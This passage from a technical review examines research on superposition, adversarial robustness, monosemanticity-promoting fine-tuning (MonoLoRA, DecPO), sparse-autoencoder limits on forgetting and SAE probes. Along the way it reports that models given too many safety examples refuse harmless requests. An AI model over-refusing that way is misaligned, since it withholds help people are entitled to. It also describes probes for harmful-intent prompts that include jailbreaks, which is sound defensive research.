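Stevinson and colleagues use these results to rule out another explanation, that narrow networks are worse at everything. As the layer widened, accuracy on corrupted images rose along with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack barely changed. The same results also weaken the interference explanation. Overlap fell by four fifths, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points, and the share of correct answers that survived the attack fell. Interference in the final layer evidently isn't the main reason these networks are easy to fool. Interference in earlier layers could be, but the experiment didn't measure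 or control it.

The researchers also found that the pattern could appear without a narrow layer. As they increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may create weaknesses. But this correlation again concerns the form of successful attacks and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

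They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim it is necessary. The toy experiments support the first point well. The image networks stayed easy to fool even when overlap was low, which suggests that vulnerability doesn't require much interference in the final layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks.

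### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If interference makes networks vulnerable, then training them to resist attacks should reduce the interference. Adversarial training did this in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, but they had to use attacks 80% as large as the input to eliminate superposition completely.

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used SAEs on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. With the number of active SAE units held fixed, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because a network with fewer features in the same space should be easier for an SAE to reconstruct. They say they have no other hypothesis for the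 lower error.

Adversarial training might instead help an SAE by making activations vary along fewer directions, or by making their size more regular, without changing how much the remaining features overlap. The survey also notes that nobody has tested such confounds. Gorton and Lewis did remove the simplest one by rescaling each network's activations to a common mean and spread.

They also found that in the last stage of ResNet-18, a clean image activated about 126 SAE units on average, while an image altered by PGD activated about 351. This fits the idea that attacks work by pushing many features at once. But images altered by a simpler, one-step attack activated about 128, hardly more than clean images. An SAE fitted to ordinary images may also need more units to describe any sufficiently unusual activation, whatever the cause.

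Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different estimate and found that adversarial training can change it in either direction. They fit an SAE and calculate pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to unit i. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

and dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. If two units have equal shares, F is 2. If one has 90% of the activation and the other 10%, F is about 1.4. On toy networks, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights.

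Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks of increasing strength. On two-class tasks, the number of effective features as much as doubled. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Small networks lost features and large ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the count in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. The researchers conclude that networks with spare capacity resist attacks by adding features, while networks already near capacity lose some.

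Some results didn't fit this pattern. Moderate attacks during training sometimes increased the number of features, while stronger ones reduced it below its starting level. The researchers had no explanation for this.

Bereska and colleagues' findings contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features per neuron. The researchers say the findings also contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, but F measures how widely activation is spread over SAE units, not how much the units' directions overlap. F can rise because a network uses its existing features more evenly, or because a wide network adds features at right angles to those it already has. Neither change would give an attacker more interference to exploit.

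The two ResNet-18 results could both be right. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so by Bereska and colleagues' account the ImageNet networks are more likely to lose features. The studies also measure different things, and neither applies both measures to the same networks.

### Are robust networks easier to interpret?

Earlier researchers found that adversarially trained image models have features that people recognise more easily. Bereska and colleagues point out that less superposition can't be the whole explanation if some robust networks have more features after adversarial training. They suggest that the training might instead replace shortcuts with features closer to those people use.

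*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measured interpretability more directly, in a language model. Elimadi continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens, one normally and one with attacks that altered the numerical vectors representing each token. Someone typing a prompt can't alter these vectors directly. The attacks raised the normally trained model's loss by 1.64, but the adversarially trained model's by only 0.36.

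A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less squared error than the other model's. On a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, 1,196 SAE units were active in the robust model, compared with 1,612 in the other. Both models answered correctly more than 99% of the time.

Elimadi then asked how many of the model's roughly 32,500 internal connections are needed to explain its behaviour. The test keeps the selected connections' normal activity, replaces the activity of all the others with activity from a prompt in which the names are swapped, and measures how much of the normal performance remains.

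| Performance recovered | Connections needed, ordinary model | Connections needed, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model would leave an analyst far less to examine for a nearly complete account, but would offer no benefit for a rough one. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks and with a second set of training text.

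Adversarial training also made the model perform worse on prompts that contained no attack. On a task that involves choosing a year later than a given one, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.44 (the maximum is 1). The study doesn't show that less superposition produced the smaller circuits, since adversarial training changes much else about a model and SAE error is only a rough guide to superposition.

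### Fragile patterns as a rival explanation

The best-known rival explanation concerns the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can destroy or reverse. Gorton and Lewis's title is a reply to theirs.

A fragile pattern can make a classifier vulnerable without any superposition. Suppose a faint texture has strength 0.01 in every cat photograph and −0.01 in every dog photograph. A classifier that relied on a neuron devoted to this texture would label every ordinary photograph correctly, but an attacker could reverse its answer by changing the texture's strength by just over 0.01. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, by contrast, the right answer never depends on a faint pattern, and attacks succeed only when classes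 overlap. Either mechanism can therefore make a model vulnerable on its own, and a real network may have both.

The main evidence for fragile patterns comes from an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a network mistook them for another class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The natural explanation is that the alterations contained patterns that belong to the labelled class.

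Gorton and Lewis reply that the alterations could instead contain interfering combinations of useful features. A new network would presumably have to arrange its features much as the first one did to learn anything from these. Stevinson and colleagues' transfer results show that networks can end up with similar arrangements when the data constrain them strongly enough, so this explanation is possible, but unlike the fragile-pattern explanation, it has to assume that this happened.

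Researchers could separate the explanations by training several networks on the same images while forcing their features into different arrangements. If vulnerability comes mainly from interference, attacks designed for one network should work poorly on the others. If it comes from fragile patterns, the attacks should still transfer, because every network has learned the same patterns. It would be easy to fix the class directions in the final layer, but the earlier layers might still end up alike, and attacks could then transfer even if interference were the cause. A sharp fall in transfer would therefore be more informative than no change.

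A second test would keep a network's features the same and give them more room. The network should become more robust if interference makes it easy to fool, but change little if the cause is fragile patterns. Stevinson and colleagues came close to this test with wider final layers, which made networks only very slightly more robust. This result favours fragile patterns, or interference elsewhere in the network.

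The two accounts may also be connected. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. Less superposition would then be partly a side effect of becoming robust. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 neurons, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as fragile. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested.

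The experiment's design made this result hard to avoid. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input's length. Based on the published settings, that budget was at least about five times the size of a weak feature, so the attacker could overwhelm any of them, while dropping one barely increased the network's error. The toy networks also had to reconstruct their inputs rather than predict labels, so their weak features didn't help predict a label the way fragile patterns in photographs do. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes can happen, but not that it explains robust image classifiers.

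### Has anyone made a full-size model robust this way?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have made a full-size model harder to fool by reducing its superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis say they could test only one direction of cause and effect in ResNet-18, because they had no method for controlling superposition in a real network. Later studies either train models against attacks and then measure superposition, or control the overlap between features only in toy networks and final layers.

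The closest attempts changed the architecture. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into narrower ones while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. This lowered measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, including for classifiers built on the image model CLIP. But random splits worked nearly as well, and these results are about accuracy, not resistance to attack.

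No one has therefore measured how much clean accuracy a full-size model loses when superposition is removed. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and Gorton and Lewis explain this by arguing that a network with less superposition has room for fewer features. Their account implies an unavoidable trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness in a network of fixed size. Adding dimensions also reduces overlap between features. When Stevinson and colleagues did this in their CIFAR-10 networks, clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but the networks remained almost as easy to fool.

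## Does encouraging monosemanticity help when language models are fine-tuned?

Two methods meant to make language models more monosemantic during fine-tuning have improved some results, but neither study shows that monosemanticity was the reason. MonoLoRA kept a chat model's harm score low after training on film reviews, but made almost no difference after training on general instructions. DecPO improved preference training on Llama 2 and helped less on Llama 3. In 2026, several teams used SAEs to limit what a model forgets as it learns new tasks. Some of their gains are large, but the most successful version protects every SAE feature equally and doesn't depend on finding the right concepts.

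### How MonoLoRA works

Fine-tuning every weight of a large language model is expensive, so practitioners often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction beside it. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

y = W₀x + ABx,

where B reduces x to r numbers and A expands them to the size of the output. Zhang and colleagues used r = 8 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta chat model from 2023. Each matrix they adapted has about 16.8 million weights, while its A and B have 65,536 between them. After training, one can add the product AB to W₀, and the model runs as fast as before.

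MonoLoRA puts a ReLU, written σ here, around each step of the correction:

y = W₀x + σ(Aσ(Bσ(x))).

The innermost ReLU discards the negative entries of x, the middle one sets some of the r units to zero, and the outer one makes the correction non-negative. MonoLoRA can therefore raise an entry of the layer's output but never lower it. The correction is also no longer linear, so no matrix can reproduce it. This means it can't be merged into W₀, and the model has to compute it separately every time it runs.

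It isn't obvious that this makes the model's own neurons more monosemantic. W₀x rarely has zero entries, so adding non-negative numbers to it doesn't make the sum sparse. Zhang and colleagues also applied the corrections to the attention matrices that produce queries and values. (Queries help determine which earlier tokens the model uses, and values carry the information it takes from them.) Within one attention head, a model could mix the entries of the value vectors in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the next matrix without changing its behaviour, so there is no particular reason for a single entry to represent a single concept.

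The only evidence of monosemanticity is sparsity, measured as the share of zeros among the correction's intermediate activations. This was between 37% and 46% for MonoLoRA and zero for LoRA, which contains no ReLU. Applying a ReLU to random numbers that are equally often positive and negative would produce 50% zeros, so MonoLoRA's activations are no sparser than chance. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that many criteria in use are inconclusive. It proposes two conditions that sparsity doesn't test: a monosemantic unit must correspond to one causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation.

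### Did MonoLoRA keep the model safe?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. To test whether MonoLoRA prevents it, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on either SST-2, which contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, or Dolly, which contains instructions with responses. They then used two classifiers, ShieldGemma-9B and Beavertails-7B, to score the models' responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The ShieldGemma score is an average across dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content.

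| Fine-tuned on | Method | ShieldGemma harm score | Beavertails harm score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original chat model | 4.83 | 20.9 | 88.65 on SST-2, 10.21 on Dolly |
| SST-2 | LoRA | 7.90 | 20.6 | 92.78 |
| SST-2 | MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 20.0 | 94.84 |
| Dolly | LoRA | 6.12 | 23.8 | 14.08 |
| Dolly | MonoLoRA | 6.04 | 22.6 | 14.48 |

(Lower harm scores are better. The task score is accuracy on SST-2 and, on Dolly, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer.)

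Fine-tuning on SST-2 with LoRA raised the ShieldGemma harm score by 64%, while MonoLoRA lowered it by 27%. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the score by about a quarter with both methods. The Beavertails classifier, however, detected no damage from LoRA on SST-2. If its score is the percentage of 1,000 responses classified as unsafe, the two methods differ by six responses on SST-2.

MonoLoRA's score on SST-2 also needs explaining, because it is lower than the roughly 4.83 expected from a method that only preserved the original safety training. The SST-2 prompt restricts answers to "positive" or "negative", and the model was trained on each example 20 times. If it learned to answer everything in one word, a harm classifier would rate it as very safe even if it had stopped refusing anything. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models refused or how long their answers were, so the scores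 don't show whether this happened.

Training also made 20 passes through SST-2 but only one through Dolly, so the model had much more opportunity to overfit on SST-2, where MonoLoRA helped. This is consistent with MonoLoRA acting as a regulariser, as non-negative fine-tuning appeared to do in the image experiments. To test this, MonoLoRA could be compared with ordinary LoRA using fewer passes, a lower learning rate or a smaller r, tuned to reach the same task accuracy. If one of these kept the harm score as low, the ReLUs would have no special advantage.

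MonoLoRA's accuracy gain over LoRA is smaller than it looks. The SST-2 scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 872, the size of the dataset's public validation set. If the models were tested on that set, MonoLoRA classified 18 more sentences correctly than LoRA.

### Preference training with a decorrelation penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to a response y, and π₀(y) the probability from the model it started as. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the loss is

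L = −log s( β log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] ),

where s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. The quantity inside s is the reward margin. At the start of training it is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If β = 0.1 and training makes y₁ twice as likely and y₂ half as likely, the margin rises to 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

DPO's loss never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by pushing the preferred and rejected responses further apart. Yan and colleagues argue that this makes DPO overfit when there are few preference pairs, because the model can exploit superficial patterns that happen to distinguish the preferred responses. Their method, DecPO, adds the penalty ‖zzᵀ − I‖² with a weight of 0.0001, where z contains normalised activations from the MLP in one block of the model. The penalty is the sum of the squared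 differences between the activations' correlation matrix and the identity matrix. They treat a drop in correlation as a gain in monosemanticity, although decorrelation doesn't measure monosemanticity.

Yan and colleagues tested models on three tasks. In the toxicity task, the model has to continue a toxic passage without being toxic. In cognitive reframing, it has to offer a positive thought about a difficult situation. In the sycophancy task, it has to avoid simply giving the answer that matches a user's stated views. The table shows the percentage of responses that met the criteria. L1 is DPO with a penalty on the absolute size of activations.

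| Model | Task | DPO | DPO + L1 | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | Toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| | Reframing | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | Toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| | Reframing | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| | Sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | Toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| | Reframing | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
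| | Sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

DecPO beat DPO in all nine comparisons, by an average of 10.3 points on the Llama 2 base model, 8.4 on the chat model and 3.8 on Llama 3. That consistency is some evidence that DecPO is better, but the size of each gap is uncertain. Yan and colleagues give the number of toxicity training pairs (24,576) but not the sizes of the test sets. Every toxicity score is a whole number, which suggests 100 test prompts. If so, the difference between 56% and 44% has a standard error of about 7 points. The sycophancy scores for the Llama 2 base model and Llama 3 are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests 45 questions and would make the sycophancy gain on Llama 3 a difference of two answers.

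The choice of block may also have inflated DecPO's results. Performance depended heavily on the block, with middle blocks best for toxicity and very early ones best for reframing. If the researchers chose the block by its score on the test prompts, DecPO had many chances to do well, while DPO had only one. Suppose someone tries eight equally good settings, each measured with an independent error of 5 points. The highest-scoring one will look about 7 points better than it is. The real bias would be smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same prompts and so share some of their error.

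GPT-3.5 judged the responses. It was told to pass a response to a toxic passage only if the response continued the text and was non-toxic, so refusals counted as failures. This is why the Llama 2 chat model, which often began with an apology, scored lower than the base model. A higher score could therefore come from less toxicity or from fewer refusals. In the sycophancy data, the preferred answer is reasonable but goes against the user's profile. For an animal-rights campaigner, for example, it defends eating animal products. A model could do well by learning to disagree with users rather than to be accurate.

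### Less overfitting or more monosemanticity?

The case for monosemanticity in DecPO would be stronger if other ways of encouraging it also helped. The L1 penalty encourages sparse activations directly, but it beat plain DPO in only five of the nine comparisons and did worse on all three tasks with the Llama 2 chat model. Yan and colleagues also tried to increase sparsity by replacing the smooth activation function in Llama's MLP blocks with a ReLU, but the model collapsed. Sparsity and monosemanticity are different properties, so these results don't settle whether monosemanticity helps, but they give no support to the idea that DecPO works by making activations sparser.

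With DecPO, the reward margin rose on both the training pairs and the evaluation pairs, unlike with a typical regulariser, which makes a model fit its training data less closely, as non-negative fine-tuning did with the image network. DecPO's penalty seems to have helped the model separate preferred from rejected responses in general, perhaps because it pushes the activations for different texts apart.

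Yan and colleagues give another reason to think DecPO reduces overfitting. During DPO, decorrelation rose quickly and then fell. They interpret the fall as a sign of overfitting, and it was smaller with DecPO. But DecPO penalises correlation directly, so it would limit the fall whether or not the model was overfitting. Accuracy on new prompts at each stage of training would be better evidence.

MonoLoRA's results fit the overfitting explanation better, since the method helped after 20 passes through the data but barely helped after one. To attribute the gains in either study to monosemanticity, researchers would still have to show that the trained models' units respond to fewer concepts and that this change predicts the gains better than reduced overfitting does.

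### Limiting forgetting with sparse autoencoders

Later research has mostly focused instead on how a model can learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. A standard method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how important each weight was to an earlier task and penalises changes to the important ones. But if a weight is used for several unrelated concepts, protecting it for one also restricts changes to the others. In 2026, researchers began limiting changes in SAE features rather than weights, hoping to protect old knowledge more selectively.

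*SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from MonoLoRA's, stores a model's activations on a few examples from each finished task. During later training, it passes the stored and current activations through a fixed SAE and penalises changes in the direction of the feature vector and in the strength of the features that were active before. On TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that range from financial sentiment to code completion, the final average score was 52.70%, and earlier tasks had lost an average of 0.46 points. The score was 2.3 points higher than the strongest published rival's, and forgetting was 34% lower.

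This SAE probably had not learned one concept per unit. It has 32,768 units but was trained on about 16,000 activation vectors, at most 2,000 from each of eight named text sources. An SAE with twice as many units as training examples has little chance of finding which patterns recur. This SAE still reconstructed new activations accurately, but that doesn't require monosemantic units.

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, ran a broader comparison with SAEs on Google's Gemma-2 9B and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. They define a feature's drift d as the average change in its activation during training. Each protected feature has a budget ε, and drift beyond it adds a penalty proportional to max(0, d − ε)². With a budget of 0.1, a drift of 0.08 adds no penalty, while a drift of 0.3 adds one proportional to 0.04. A second penalty applies when features that the new task uses change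 too little, so that the model can't avoid forgetting by learning nothing.

The method has two variants. The data-free variant identifies the features the new task uses and protects the others. It stores only a 197-kilobyte record per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC. The replay variant stores activations from 200 training sequences per task and protects every feature on those sequences. The table shows the average score over all tasks at the end of training. MedCL is a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. O-LoRA uses no SAE and gives each task its own LoRA correction, at right angles to the earlier ones.

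| Method | Gemma-2, TRACE | Gemma-2, MedCL | Llama-3.1, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.482 | 0.556 |
| EWC | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.564 |
| SAE, data-free | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.575 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 | 0.519 | 0.597 |
| SAE with replay | 0.559 | 0.620 | 0.601 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.509 | 0.602 |

The replay variant's result on MedCL is the best evidence here that SAE-based limits are useful. It beat every other method by at least 0.10, and its score varied by only about 0.009 between training runs. On TRACE, O-LoRA did best with Gemma and tied with the replay variant on Llama, although O-LoRA adds parameters with every task. The data-free variant beat EWC on TRACE with Gemma by 0.015, about as much as scores varied between runs. A simple alternative, mixing 10% of the old training examples into each new task, scored 0.542 on TRACE with Gemma.

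Ning and colleagues also tested whether SAE features separate tasks better than neurons do. A linear classifier trying to pick out the units relevant to a task scored 0.87 to 0.88 with SAE features and 0.50 with neurons, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a second test, protecting weights for one task restricted other tasks' features 91–96% as strongly as the features it was meant to protect. Protecting SAE features instead reduced this to 43–61%. The second test measures restriction in SAE features, which favours a method that acts on those features directly. The two tests are still better evidence for the proposed mechanism than anything in the MonoLoRA or DecPO studies.

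The mechanism applies mainly to the data-free variant, which requires selecting features to protect and made the smaller gains. The replay variant protects all 16,384 features on the stored texts, so knowing which concept each one represents doesn't help. It also acts on the features before the SAE sets the weak ones to zero, when each feature is a weighted sum of the entries of the model's hidden state plus a constant. Limiting changes to every feature therefore amounts to limiting changes to the hidden state, more strongly in some directions than in others. The SAE may provide a good set of directions, but its features don't need to be monosemantic for that.

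Research on image networks points the same way. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, use an SAE to find the directions in which its units are most sensitive to a change in the network's activations, and then penalise drift along those directions. Combined with replayed examples, this beat the strongest conventional method they tested by 12.15 points on CIFAR-100, 4.79 on a dataset of bird species and 3.22 on artistic versions of ImageNet classes. (It also used more memory than those methods.)

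Faber and colleagues don't assume that the directions correspond to individual concepts. Their main experiments use SAEs with fewer units than the activations have dimensions, which is too few to give each feature in superposition its own unit. Larger SAEs performed about as well, although they should have had a clear advantage if separating concepts were what reduced forgetting.

### Other ways to restrict fine-tuning

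Some methods reduce forgetting without using interpretable features. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) trains about a tenth of a language model's attention heads and freezes the rest, along with all the MLP blocks. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same data lowered its scores from 74.23 to 56.34 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 88.14 to 61.89 on a set of science questions. Training only the selected heads caused substantially less forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA. The selected heads are specialised by task, but a head that matters for arithmetic problems may still do many different things.

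Developers can also prepare a model for later fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the original safety training so that the model's safety reward stays high when its behaviour later shifts. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions that can weaken safety training. The models trained with this method kept more of their safety reward as they moved further from their starting point. The method does not restrict the model's features, so safety behaviour can become more durable without trying to make neurons monosemantic.

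Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data is another option, but *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* found that too many of them made models refuse harmless requests. A model can therefore have a low harm score but be less useful, which is a reason to test MonoLoRA and similar methods on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Ning and colleagues' replay method is well suited to testing whether monosemantic features matter. An experimenter could keep the same stored texts and training procedure but replace the SAE with a random set of directions of the same size, or apply the limits to the hidden state itself, tuning the strength of each version separately. If the SAE version still forgot less, its directions would be better than arbitrary ones. The next step would be to compare SAEs that rebuild activations equally well but differ in how monosemantic their units are. This comparison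 would show that separating concepts helps a model keep what it has learned only if the more monosemantic SAEs led to less forgetting.

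## Do sparse autoencoder features classify better on noisy or unfamiliar text?

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features usually don't classify noisy or unfamiliar text better. In the largest test, on 113 text classification tasks, probes on SAE features did no better on average than ordinary probes when labels were wrong or examples were scarce, and they often did worse on unfamiliar text. A Google DeepMind team got a similar result when classifying harmful requests. The main exception is a system that finds personal data in customers' messages, where SAE features did better despite wrong labels and the move from synthetic to real text.

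### Why SAE features might help

An ordinary text probe is a classifier fitted to a language model's activations at one layer, often those for the last token of the text. Both negative studies used Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 Google model with 3,584 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe has 3,584 weights to fit. An SAE probe first converts the activations into 16,000 or more features, most of them zero. The experimenter typically keeps the features whose averages differ most between the two classes and fits a classifier to those alone.

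If one feature already marks the right concept, a probe on that feature alone should need fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels. It has only one weight and one offset, so it can't fit a mislabelled text without misclassifying others, whereas a probe with 3,584 weights can fit almost any labelling of 100 texts, including a wrong one.

Finding the right feature also takes labels, but not many. If each of 16,000 features fired on a random half of the texts, about 31 would perfectly match or reverse the labels on 10 texts by chance. With 20 labelled texts, the expected number would be 0.03.

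As with images, though, an SAE can lose information from the hidden state but can't add any, so its features help a classifier only if the benefit of having fewer patterns to fit outweighs that loss. Fereidouni and colleagues found that single SAE units separate concepts better than single coordinates of the hidden state. This doesn't show that SAE features would outperform an ordinary probe, which can combine thousands of coordinates.

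### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a historical figure was a politician or whether a headline came from the front page. They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, each tried with ten settings: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features from SAEs with between 16,000 and a million units. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

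The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly when SAE probes were included. An extra option can lower the test score because the best validation score may be due to luck.

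They expected SAE features to be more useful in four harder settings.

| Setting | What the researchers changed | Average effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts altered in eight tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

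In the harder settings, the procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks. When there were very few examples, this was partly because many methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. The first three results also held for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but the researchers did not repeat the covariate-shift test on that model.

In the label-noise tests, the validation labels were wrong too, so the researchers instead compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, which used 128 features from the smallest SAE. The SAE probe beat logistic regression on many tasks but did poorly on others as noise increased.

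Their preliminary results showed the opposite, with an SAE probe beating logistic regression on more than 60% of tasks at the highest noise rates. That probe used a much wider SAE than the final one and penalised the squares of its weights rather than their absolute values. Both comparisons used logistic regression, so a change in the type of baseline can't explain the reversal. The result for wrong labels may therefore depend on the design of the SAE probe.

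The study also tests naturally occurring label errors, using CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority verdicts. Logistic regression, a 128-feature SAE probe and a single SAE feature that fires on ungrammatical text all had about the same accuracy. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst, so the single feature was less influenced by wrong labels. But it also learned less from correct labels, since it must have done worse on the other sentences for overall accuracy to be about equal.

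A stronger baseline removed much of another apparent advantage. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better on one dataset if they used each feature's maximum over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The researchers then gave the ordinary probe the whole text as well. If x_t is the activation vector for token t, its score is

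Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q).

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe detects there. With these probes available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) write that early gains repeatedly disappeared during the project once they found a strong enough baseline. They also tried eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found no significant improvement from newer ones.

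### When the test text is unfamiliar

In the covariate-shift test, the researchers translated the test texts for three tasks, altered names or substituted cartoon characters in three more, and used harder versions of two standard benchmarks. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature detected it almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the test texts were in French, the feature didn't fire on the translated phrase at all, and its AUC was 0.64.

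This feature looks monosemantic, since it responds to one recognisable concept, "living room" in English. It generalised badly because that concept is narrower than the one the task required. Separating concepts helps with unfamiliar data only if those concepts still apply there.

Irrelevant features were a smaller problem. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then kept only the top one. This raised AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a task on logical entailment, much less than the original drop. It made the probe worse at recognising politicians.

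In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a user intends harm, using 4,046 prompts given to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocuous, such as a word count. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocuous requests.

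An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones than the ordinary probe did. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The ordinary probe scored almost perfectly, so this test left little room for SAE features to do better. Smith and colleagues also used SAE features to clean the data before the comparison. One feature that separated the classes well seemed to detect question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed such formatting differences for both kinds of probe, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the SAE.

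They suggest several explanations for the SAEs' poor result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't help much. If it is, the SAE may represent those concepts badly or miss some. It may also represent misleading cues as clearly as useful ones, so limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't make it more likely to rely on the useful ones.

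Their own measurements support the idea that the SAE discards some useful information, which evidently matters mainly on unfamiliar prompts. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, without limiting it to a few features. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. After the SAE was trained on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039.

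### Finding personal data in real messages

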